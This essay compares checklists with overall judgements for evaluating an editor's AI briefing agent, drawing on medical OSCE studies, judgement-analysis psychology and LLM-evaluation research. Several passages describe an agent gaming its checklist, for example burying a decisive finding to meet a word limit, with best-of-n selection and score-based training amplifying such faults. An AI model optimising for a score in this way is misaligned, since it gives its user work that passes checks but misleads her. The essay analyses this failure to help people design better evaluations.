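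An AI agent earns no wage, so this applies only by analogy. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is giving the agent the rules as guidance, without using the score to train it or select its drafts. The model applies more directly to cases where a checklist does no harm. One is when work on a listed quality also improves an unlisted one. For example, tracing every figure to a primary source may lead the agent to the January trial of the electric buses. Another is when the agent has spare capacity. If the editor lets it work longer and it spends 5 extra units on the listed qualities, it reaches $a = 7$ and $b = 8$, and quality rises from 4.24 to 5.47. But she can't extend the reader's five minutes, so once a briefing is full, anything the agent adds to satisfy a rule displaces something else.

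Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. The editor could have one agent write the briefing without being scored and a second agent check its sources. Both agents would still have to share the same 800 words, so she would have to decide whose work takes priority when there isn't room for both.

### How the pressure reaches a personal agent

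How far an agent moves along the effort curve depends on what people do with its scores. Training on the score applies the most pressure because it changes the model itself, and the changes persist when nobody is grading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's score on medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physicians' separate criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Spangher and colleagues found that the more their preference models emphasised written criteria, the more unwritten preference they lost, but not the reverse. The editor is unlikely to train a model on her five rules, but the company that supplies her agent may have trained it on other people's checklists. Criteria she has never seen would then affect the agent's work for her.

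Choosing the best-scoring of several drafts leaves the model unchanged, but it can make a rare fault common. Suppose one draft in ten hides the decisive finding and scores 1, while the rest state it openly but run over the word limit and score 0.8. If the editor takes a single draft, she gets a hidden finding 10% of the time. If a program picks the best-scoring of eight drafts, that rises to 57% ($1 - 0.9^8$), and with twenty drafts it reaches 88%. The increase would be smaller if some of the drafts that stated the finding openly also scored 1. Selection only picks from what the agent already writes, so it cannot produce the more unusual failures that training might.

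An agent that revises its work against the list before submitting it can make the work worse in a single revision. The long briefing, which the editor accepted, fails only the word limit. Told to remove sixty words, the agent might cut the sentence about winter range and mention the trial in a clause further down. The score would rise from 0.8 to 1, but the editor would reject the result. Once every criterion passes, though, the list gives the agent no reason to keep revising. With five pass-or-fail rules, that may take only a round or two, whereas a grader that awards points for ever better counter-arguments gives the agent a reason to continue.

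The editor can also optimise for the checklist herself by changing the instruction file until scores go up. She makes few changes and reads some of the results, so she has a good chance of noticing if quality declines. But if the grader's criteria come from the same file, deleting a rule that the agent keeps failing turns 4/5 into 4/4 without improving the briefings. Even if she leaves the criteria alone, rewording the file twenty times and testing it on the same ten briefings will partly fit it to those ten. She can guard against this by setting aside a few assignments and testing the file on them only at the end.

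An agent that reads the rules once and then writes is under much less pressure to optimise for them, because no score feeds back into the text. The rules may still distract it from other things, especially if they are long or emphatic. But it is more likely to be at the point where following the list still improves the work. If it hides a decisive finding, that is more likely because nobody told it not to than because it was optimising for the list.

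Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, and the editor can run a similar test. She could have the agent do the same twenty assignments twice, once after only reading the rules and once revising its work against the checklist, and then compare each pair without knowing which briefing was revised. If the revised briefings score higher on the checklist but she mostly prefers the others, the revision has gone too far.

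## Checklists and overall ratings in the assessment of people

The editor can only guess how often her checklist and her verdicts disagree until she has scored many briefings both ways. Medical schools have made this comparison with students and doctors for decades, mostly in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which dates from the 1970s. Candidates rotate through stations, with a few minutes at each for one clinical task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. An examiner watches and fills in a checklist, an overall rating or both.

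### How examiners score a station

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a final-year examination at the University of Leeds. Between 250 and 270 students each went through 13 twelve-minute stations, and a typical station had a 13-item checklist. Some items allowed partial credit. For example, a student who measured blood pressure to within 5% got full marks, and one who came within 10% got partial marks. The examiner also graded each student's overall performance at the station on a five-point scale from fail to excellent pass.

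Many older checklists are cruder, since each item is either done or not done. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) counted only lists of this kind as checklists in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*. The average list in their review had 19 items.

An overall rating is the nearest medical equivalent of the editor's overall verdict, but it is often more structured than hers. The rating scales in the review had six items on average. These items are broader than checklist items and allow several grades. Examiners can use one scale for many tasks but need a separate checklist for each task. Much of this research therefore compares a long list of narrow questions with a short list of broad ones.

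### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known evidence against checklists. The study compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians in two psychiatric interviews. The physicians got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores, which is a fault in the checklist if experience makes doctors better at these interviews.

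The usual explanation is that experts need fewer steps to reach a decision, so they skip items on the list. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, adds that a tick doesn't record why a candidate asked a question. She imagines two students who each see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said suggests migraine. The other asks every patient these questions. Both get the marks, although a physician in the room could tell that the first student understands more.

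Chumley also blames the way panels write checklists. Experts differ widely in what they would ask a particular patient, so a panel keeps the items everyone accepts, such as asking when the symptoms started, which takes little medical knowledge. The editor doesn't need a panel's agreement, but she may still favour rules that nobody could object to.

The evidence that experts take fewer steps is weaker than the explanation's popularity suggests. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, a later study with the same three group sizes, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) recorded interviews and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the experts said, a difference in the expected direction. But the groups differed significantly only in how they used summary statements, and the researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were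 too subtle to count and classify.

The 1999 result has other possible explanations. The clerks and residents had probably taken similar examinations more recently than the physicians, and may have known that asking every question earns marks. The examiners may have recognised an experienced doctor by her manner and rated her generously. The checklist scores may also have been partly right, since a physician who no longer asks a depressed patient about suicidal thoughts has skipped a step that matters, however fluent the rest of her interview is. Two stations in one specialty are not enough to choose between these explanations.

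### The surgical comparison

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, studied 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two surgeons marked each performance. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating. The other gave only an overall rating, so the checklist could not have influenced it.

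The study measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when candidates who do well at one station tend to do well at the others. Alpha was .79 for the checklists, .89 for the overall ratings that followed a checklist and .85 for those given without one. The checklist scores alone explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. The two surgeons' overall ratings together explained 72.5%, which was not significantly more than either explained alone. Regehr and colleagues found similar results when they used the scores to predict independent assessments of the finished operations.

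The surgical results support a milder conclusion than the psychiatric interviews do. The checklists provided a good deal of information about skill, but the overall ratings provided more. Filling in a checklist first did not make a surgeon's overall rating more reliable or more valid.

Part of the difference in reliability may have little to do with how well examiners judge skill. Ilgen and colleagues note that nearly all studies with several stations used the same rating scale throughout but a different checklist for each task, and that familiarity with a scale may make its scores more consistent. In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) had examiners score 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single overall rating at each of eight stations. The two methods were equally reliable, though the checklists took more work, and both had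 similar correlations with a multiple-choice test.

### How far the finding generalises

By 2019, many medical educators assumed that checklists miss growing expertise. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested this with three rounds of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. They found that checklists rarely missed growth that the ratings detected. At only one of the 27 stations did ratings rise with training while checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fit neither pattern.

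Two related studies agree. Pugh, Touchie and colleagues (2014), in *Progress testing*, examined 69 residents at ten stations. Both kinds of score varied significantly with year of training, and they correlated at .93. Halman, Fu and Pugh tested 91 residents with a checklist and three rating scales, and those scores also varied significantly with year of training. The three studies are not fully independent, since Pugh is an author of all of them and all tested internal medicine residents in the same years of training.

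None of these studies included practising experts. If doctors start to skip steps only after ten years in practice, a comparison of first-year and fourth-year residents would not detect it. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, did include experts. Consultants had the highest median checklist score, at 307, compared with 264 for residents and 110 for interns. An ultrasound examination probably leaves less room for useful shortcuts than a psychiatric interview does.

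The review by Ilgen and colleagues covers 45 studies and 1,819 trainees. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well using either instrument (.81 for checklists and .78 for ratings), but ratings were more consistent across stations (.80 against .69). Both usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the rating scale. However, nearly all the studies concerned technical tasks such as surgery and endoscopy, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other kinds of work. The review therefore provides little evidence about interviews, where the 1999 result came from. The internal medicine examinations are probably a better test of that result.

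Some later studies still favour overall ratings. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found that checklists of emergency skills had poor validity and broader scales had good validity. They estimated that a reliable result would take five to thirteen examiners using checklists, or four using the scales. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026) called the best way to score an OSCE debatable.

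Chumley suggests one way to reconcile these results. She thinks checklists are ideal for tasks that people should do the same way every time, such as inserting an intravenous line or preparing an aeroplane for take-off, but suit diagnosis less well, because good doctors take different routes. The particular case, checklist or examiner must also matter a good deal. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two scores of 93 Saudi students at 20 stations and found that the variance they shared ranged from 35% to 87%. Even at three history-taking stations in the same examination, it was 44%, 67% and 85%.

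### Disagreements about the same candidate

Two scores can both rise with training and still disagree about many individuals. Ilgen and colleagues found an average correlation of .76 between checklist scores and ratings. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, they rank a randomly chosen pair of candidates in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

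With a correlation of $r = 0.76$, the scores would rank about 23% of pairs in opposite orders. Even with the correlation of .93 that Pugh and colleagues found, the figure would be 12%. These reversals matter to someone who uses a checklist to choose between two drafts.

Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, looked at such disagreements station by station. One station had 230 students:

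| | Overall grade: clear pass | Overall grade: borderline or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed on the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The two scores give different results for 35 students, or 15%. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because all 26 students in the upper right cell had borderline grades, and no student whom the examiner clearly failed passed the checklist. The nine in the lower left cell are more striking, because they failed the checklist even though the examiner judged each of them a clear pass. At another station, 25 students were in this position, and only eight passed the checklist but not the examiner's grading.

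Pell and colleagues suggest that checklist scores and overall ratings can disagree because examiners respond to behaviour the checklist omits, such as unsafe practice, or give credit for things it does not require. They also mention poor training and unusually strict or lenient examiners, so a disagreement does not by itself show that the checklist is flawed. Over four years, they found a substantial disparity, or a lopsided split among the borderline students, at roughly 15 to 20% of stations.

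The editor could draw up the same table for her briefings. Several briefings like the buried one would suggest a missing rule, and several like the long one would suggest a rule that is too strict. She should look at the two cells separately, because if each held 18 briefings, the checklist and the editor would accept the same number overall while disagreeing about 36.

Better weights remove only some disagreements. Homer and colleagues rescored one examination with simpler weights, which changed the outcome for eight candidates, or 3% of the total. They describe this as about 30% of borderline candidates, but that figure depends on their assumption that a tenth of the candidates were borderline. Checklist scores matched the overall grades more closely with the original weights, which reflected expert views of what mattered. Sensible weights can therefore help with a borderline briefing,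 but not with one like the buried briefing.

### Biases in overall ratings

When a checklist and an examiner disagree, the examiner is sometimes wrong. In *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, Smee (2007) analysed a medical licensing examination with 1,587 candidates and 190 physician raters. In each of two cases, depression and delirium, one physician used a checklist and another used a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient.

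The rating scales were more internally consistent, meaning that a candidate's marks on different items agreed more closely. Alpha was .87 and .79 for the rating scales, against .55 and .64 for the checklists. But the ratings also correlated most strongly with the scores for patient interaction, and Smee warns that they may not have measured the intended part of clinical expertise. An examiner who likes how a candidate talks to a patient may give her higher marks on everything else, which psychologists call a halo effect. This would make the marks more consistent without making them more accurate. The correlation may also reflect the fact that a good manner is part of the clinical skill in an interview about depression.

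The same effect could bias the editor's verdicts. She may think an elegantly written briefing is better researched than it is. Her rule on primary sources offers some protection.

One score may also influence the other. The same examiner completed both instruments in 39 of the 45 studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, so some of the agreement between the two scores may come from examiners remembering their earlier marks. To avoid this, the editor should give her verdict before she sees the checklist score, and ideally someone or something else should complete the checklist. She can still revise her verdict afterwards if she keeps a record of both versions.

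### From a profession's standard to one person's

The medical studies give the editor good reason to expect a checklist to sometimes penalise a skilled departure from the usual steps. If the evidence on a question is one-sided and the agent says so in a sentence instead of listing counter-arguments, the briefing fails her fourth rule, though she may well prefer it to one that passes by listing four weak objections. If she wrote the rule because a weaker agent kept forgetting the other side, it may become more of a hindrance as agents improve. She could rewrite it to require that a reader can see the strongest case against the recommendation, although that is harder to check.

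The studies do not show how often this will happen to her. Their trainees often differed by several years of experience, and a first-year resident is relatively easy to tell from a fourth-year one. Twenty drafts by the same agent are probably much more alike. A checklist that distinguishes beginners from competent writers may be nearly useless for choosing among those drafts, even if it correlated strongly with overall ratings in a more varied group.

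The examiners were also applying the standards of a profession. A medical school will want to train an examiner out of an unusual personal preference or average his marks with those of others, but the editor's agent should learn her preferences. Adding raters made the scores in emergency care more reliable, but it would give the editor a better estimate of what editors in general think and might dilute her own view.

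Her consistency when she rates the same work twice matters more. The echocardiography study measured this in examiners, using a coefficient that equals 1 when repeated ratings match perfectly. The coefficient was .67 for overall ratings and .99 for total checklist scores, but .83 for average checklist item scores. This is only one study of a technical task, and a person may be more consistent about briefings than an examiner is about ultrasound.

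The surgical result also does not justify replacing the checklist with a judge model that gives an overall grade. Regehr and colleagues recommended overall ratings by experts, and their examiners were qualified surgeons. The editor is the expert on her own standards. A judge model that has seen only her five rules may give a plausible overall grade that reflects what most people like in a briefing. Before she relies on such grades, she should check that they predict her verdicts better than the checklist does, using briefings for which the model has not seen her verdicts.

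Finally, the editor's agent knows more about its checklist than most examination candidates do, because it can read all five rules. Homer and colleagues keep their scoring sheets in a secure bank, so students can only guess at the items. The medical comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how well the editor's checklist will work when the agent is trying to satisfy it.

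## What people say their criteria are and how they judge

The editor's five rules are also her description of how she judges, and that description can be wrong even if no rule is missing. She might believe that sources matter most to her and still accept thinly sourced briefings whenever they are short. Psychologists have compared people's accounts of their judgements with the judgements themselves since about 1960. Much of this work suggests that people describe their own criteria badly, but some of it suggests that part of what their accounts fail to explain is inconsistency in their judgements.

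### Recovering weights from ratings

In judgement analysis, a person rates many cases that share a set of measurable features, called cues. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

$$\hat{J} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the predicted rating, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the values of the cues, and $b_1$ to $b_k$ are the weights. The researcher also asks her how much each cue counts, often by having her divide 100 points among them, and compares her answer with the recovered weights.

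Paul Hoffman set out this approach in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). By "paramorphic" he meant that an equation can reproduce a person's ratings without describing how the person thinks. He measured each cue's share of the explained variance as $\beta_i r_i / R^2$, where $\beta_i$ is the cue's weight once all variables are on a common scale, $r_i$ is its correlation with the ratings, and $R^2$ is the proportion of variance in the ratings that the equation explains.

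Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). Three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the variance that the equations explained, and the most important cue usually accounted for more than 40%. The judges overestimated the weight they gave to minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. If the editor is like these judges, five equally weighted rules may poorly describe someone who decides mostly on length and the opening sentence.

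Some of this apparent lack of insight may come from how researchers measure it. Suppose three uncorrelated cues have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the editor's ratings, and she reports 60, 30 and 10 points, which matches the weights exactly. When cues are uncorrelated, $\beta_i$ equals $r_i$, so Hoffman's formula squares the weights and gives shares of 78%, 20% and 2%. By that measure, she has understated her main cue and overstated the minor ones, which is the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein describe. But people who divide 100 points are probably not thinking in shares of variance. The choice of measure does not explain cases where a judge puts her cues in the wrong order, though.

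People may also know more about their criteria than they can express in points. Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed students several sets of recovered weights, and many could pick out their own even though they had been poor at stating them. The editor might do better if an assistant showed her a few descriptions of possible standards and asked which matched hers.

The editor may also have no fixed weights to report. Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's predictions when more cues were available or when the other cue was more valid. Similarly, a weak source might matter a great deal to the editor in a briefing with little other evidence, but hardly at all in one that also cites a careful trial. Any single weight for sources would then be wrong for some briefings, whether she reported it or a regression estimated it.

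Two limitations of judgement analysis matter more for the editor than for a laboratory. It can recover a standard only if the cases differ on it. Her human writers never hid a decisive finding, so analysing her ratings of their work could not have shown that she objects to this. It also estimates weights only for the cues that someone thought to code. The effect of anything else on her ratings is left in the part the equation cannot reproduce, along with her inconsistency.

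### Reasons people give for a verdict

The editor is more likely to explain individual verdicts than to say how much each criterion counts. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them or of their own response to it, and sometimes aware of both but not that one had affected the other.

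In a well-known demonstration, passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment closer to the editor's work. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The students rated her on several qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Their reports were inaccurate for most of the qualities, but closely resembled the guesses of people who had not read the file and were only asked how such facts would affect a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson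 concluded that people often explain their judgements with shared theories about what usually causes them. The editor's rules may similarly be partly a list of what people think editors look for.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report on, and that several of the experiments relied on inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that the students had some access to their reasons. The stocking experiment is also unusual because the pairs were identical, so no difference between them could have been a good reason for choosing one. A person who cannot explain that choice might still explain very well why she rejected a briefing with a false figure in it.

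Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give while working on a task, when they can say what they are attending to. People who report afterwards are more likely to forget or invent what they were thinking. So it makes sense for the editor to comment on a briefing as she reads it, rather than reconstruct her reasons at the end of the month when she updates her instruction file.

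### Models that beat the judge they copy

A gap between a person's account of her criteria and her judgements can reflect a defect in the judgements as well as in the account. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two kinds of linear model that had predicted outcomes better than human judges. An actuarial model takes its weights from past outcomes. The philosophers Bishop and Trout give the example of an equation that predicts the quality of red Bordeaux vintages from their age and the weather, with weights fitted to the market prices of mature wines. A bootstrapping model takes its weights from the judge's own predictions and uses no outcome data.

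A simple model fitted to a person's judgements, rather than to outcomes, can still predict the outcomes better than the person does. Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using the judgements of 29 clinicians who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear equation to each clinician's judgements, then compared both the judgements and the equations' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated with the diagnoses at .28 and the equations' predictions at .31.

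*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which Dawes published in 1979, puts this result beside others. The figures are average correlations with the outcome:

| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
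| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |

A model can beat the judge it copies because it always gives the same answer to the same case. Let $R$ be the correlation between the model and the judge's ratings. Her ratings then consist of a part that the model reproduces and a leftover part. If $r_J$, $r_M$ and $r_E$ are the correlations of the judge, the model and the leftover part with the outcome, then

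$$r_J = R\,r_M + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;r_E$$

If the leftover part is pure noise, $r_E$ is zero and the judge is less accurate than the model whenever $R$ is below 1. But the model can also be more accurate when the leftover part contains some insight. With $R = 0.8$, the judge does better only if $r_E$ is more than a third of $r_M$. So if the model is more accurate, the judge's departures from it did more harm than good overall, though some may have been right.

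The editor's checklist also omits some of what affects her judgments. Some of this will be standards she has not written down, but some will be the effect of a bad morning or of the briefing she read just before. Adding rules to reproduce those effects would make the checklist worse.

The weights in the random column were arbitrary except that each had the right direction, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. They did about as well as the models of the judges in two rows and clearly better in the other two, while equal weights did best in all four. The judges' own weights thus seem to have contributed little, which complicates the usual conclusion that an equation distils the judge's expertise. Choosing sensible cues, knowing whether each one counted for or against an applicant, and combining them consistently mattered more. So an editor who weights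 her five rules equally is not necessarily making a serious mistake.

These studies favoured equations, however. The judges worked mostly from test scores and grades, so the equations could include nearly all the information the judges had. The editor reads whole briefings. She may notice a subordinate clause that undermines the recommendation, and none of her five cues would capture that. Her departures from the checklist may therefore reflect much more insight than a clinician's departures from a test profile.

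### Accuracy about outcomes and fidelity to a person

Goldberg and Dawes scored judges against an external measure, such as a diagnosis or a grade, whereas the editor's agent is supposed to match her own standards. A wine equation fitted to market prices may predict prices very well, but it would be a poor guide for a collector who dislikes the style that sells for high prices.

Suppose the transport office later tells the editor which briefings led to decisions it regretted. A model fitted to these reports would ignore her dislike of rhetorical questions, which presumably doesn't affect bus service, but an agent faithful to her should respect it. The model would also ignore her tendency to go easy on conclusions she likes. A model that copied her verdicts instead would reproduce this bias, which she would probably disown, while the outcome data would help her see it. She may want fidelity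 on matters of taste and accuracy on matters of fact, but she can't tell from a checklist score which of the two the agent is failing to deliver.

If the target is her settled view, an explicit model could in principle be closer to it than one of her own verdicts, because it leaves out her inconsistency. If her single verdicts match that view 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, a checklist would have to match it on more than 90% of briefings to be a better guide than a single verdict. Because the checklist also leaves out her unwritten standards, it is hard to guess whether it would do that well.

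The answer depends on how consistently she judges the same piece twice. There is some evidence on such consistency from other kinds of expert work. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced software professionals estimate the effort needed for sixty tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average and correlated at .7. That is close to the figure for the examiners who rated heart ultrasounds twice. But estimating hours is different from accepting or rejecting a piece of writing, and an editor's clear rejections are presumably more stable than her borderline ones. These studies therefore don't establish how consistent she is, which a test of her agent would have to take into account.

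### Criteria that change while people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people's criteria often change while they rate cases, whereas judgement analysis assumes that the criteria stay the same. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks of a language model's output. A model proposes criteria, which the user can edit. The user marks outputs as good or bad while the tool writes several versions of a check for each criterion, and the tool keeps the versions that best match her marks.

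Nine practitioners tried the tool on a prompt for extracting names and other entities from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they had to mark some outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Several participants went back and changed earlier marks.

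Participants sometimes changed their criteria substantially. Two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Other participants had ruled out hashtags, then realized they had not considered whether the model could extract "Nike" from "#Nike". One wanted this and another did not, yet the tool gave both the same check, which only looked for the hashtag character.

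Self-agreement is hard to measure because a changed verdict may reflect drift in the evaluator's criteria instead of inconsistency. High self-agreement can also mislead. One of the practitioners reported twice giving an output a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks. An editor who remembers her first verdict could repeat it for the same reason.

The study also provides some support for the view that many standards are merely unwritten. Eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. Like the students who recognised their own weights, they could identify criteria more easily than they could produce them. But a suggestion may create the preference it seems to reveal. The practitioners were also less happy with the finished checks, giving a median answer of 4 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the checks agreed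 with their marks.

Nine people are too few to estimate how common drift is. The sessions lasted 75 minutes at most, and the researchers supplied the task, so the participants probably had few settled views about it. An editor who has read briefings for fifteen years should drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, much as a court keeps receiving new kinds of cases. This is plausible for an agent whose model changes every few months and brings new faults, but a single short session can't establish it.

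### Discovery or reaction

Drift can raise or lower fidelity. When the editor added a rule against hidden findings, she put into words something she already cared about. The practitioners who went from "all" to "most" may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Both revisions make the checklist agree better with the person's marks, so better agreement does not show which kind of drift occurred.

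Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They studied five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Participants read a prompt, such as a request for advice about breakfast cereals, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers, generated in 2024 by different models, and could revise or add to their criteria. Each participant did this for three prompts, spending about 25 minutes on each.

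The experts wrote down much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. One dietitian, for example, required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. The dietitians had written no criteria about clear language or layout at that stage. After seeing the answers, they added or revised an average of 4.2 criteria about clarity and 1.4 about layout.

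Some of the criteria people added after seeing answers seem to be standards they already held. One dietitian, who had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended other diets she considered harmful. She surely held that opinion of these diets before she read the answer. In other cases, the answer seems to have supplied the criterion. When one answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that the verdict should come right away. The criteria of experts, lay users and language models became more similar after they saw the same answers, which suggests that they were all reacting to the same visible features.

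Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the peculiarities of its training examples. They ask how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs, but their study design cannot separate the two. No group revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the additions may have come from reviewing the criteria a second time. The study also did not test whether the revised criteria agreed better with anyone's overall verdicts.

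The two studies suggest different orders for writing criteria and reading output. One of Shankar's practitioners thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 or more examples first, while Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output. The editor can follow both pieces of advice by writing her rules first, keeping a copy, and marking which ones she adds after reading the agent's work. She can then test each added rule on old briefings by her human writers. If it helps to separate the briefings she accepted from the ones she rejected, she probably applied it before the agent existed. If it doesn't, she should check whether any of the old briefings broke it, since the rule against hidden findings would fail this test simply because none of her writers had broken it.

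She should also be careful about letting a model suggest new criteria. In this study, the language models based theirs on what the answers already contained, whereas people also responded to errors and omissions. Simple instructions may partly explain this, and newer models may do better. But a model that bases its criteria on the buried briefing could easily propose that briefings list four counter-arguments.

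### Learning criteria from comments

An editor's comments on past drafts are a record of her standards. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to turn such comments into a written rubric. A language model reads a reviewer's inline comments and drafts criteria. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and gives examples. The model then uses these criteria to predict what the reviewer wrote about particular passages. A judge model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the reviewer at the same level of detail. In each of ten rounds, the rubric-writing model is given these scores and the criteria behind each prediction, so it can split a criterion that is too broad or add one that is missing.

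On held-out comments, the average score across nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with a first-draft rubric and 4.93 with the full method. Giving the model three similar past comments instead of a rubric produced an average of 3.97. Most of the gain came from having a written rubric, and the ten rounds of refinement added relatively little.

Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviews. In the other seven, a language model generated the comments from existing rubrics, so it was already known that the standards behind them could be written down. The average gain over no rubric was about 2.4 points on those seven tasks and 0.6 on the two real ones, a difference that matters for a personal agent but is not visible in the overall average. One of the real tasks, essay review, started at 7.98 and had limited room to improve. The other, research proposal review, is the closest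 match to the editor's case because its comments came from a single reviewer. Its score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, a smaller change than the variation between runs without a rubric.

This does not prove that the reviewer had many tacit standards. A reviewer could reasonably raise any of several concerns about a passage, and the method loses points if it predicts one the reviewer didn't raise. The comments may also have been inconsistent, or too few to learn from. The rubric did become more informative, growing from five items to nine. One new item covers literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, a problem many supervisors would recognise. So the method may help find forgotten rules even if it is poor at predicting a particular person's comments.

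The test is also easier in one respect than the agent's job. Yoshida and colleagues tell the model which passage the reviewer commented on, so it never has to predict where she would object. A model using a rubric that produces excellent comments on marked passages could still object to every paragraph when none are marked. For the editor, the model would also need to predict which faults would lead her to reject a briefing and which she would only complain about.

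The reasons a person gives in comments can also be wrong. If the editor writes "unconvincing" beside paragraphs that are merely long, a rubric learned from her comments will repeat the error. Her edits and verdicts would help catch it. If she shortens those paragraphs without changing their arguments and then accepts the briefing, length was probably the problem.

### Standards drawn from interviews

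Interviewing people about their judgements is slower, but an interviewer can ask what would have changed their minds. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI develops standards for evaluating AI answers about the news. Its interviewers show senior experts AI outputs and ask which cues they noticed, what comparisons they made and what would have altered their judgement. Staff turn the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts then use these standards to label new cases, and the company adjusts a judge model until it reproduces those labels.

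For source quality, two experts who had not helped write the standards labelled about 150 citations. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The company's minimum was .67. Alpha was .83 for sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and .69 for deciding whether a source was state-controlled. It was .72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, but only .65 for the direction of any political lean.

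These figures show that two people can apply the finished standards in much the same way, but not that the standards capture everything the interviewed experts care about. For example, two people could agree perfectly on whether a text meets a word limit that the editor would sometimes waive.

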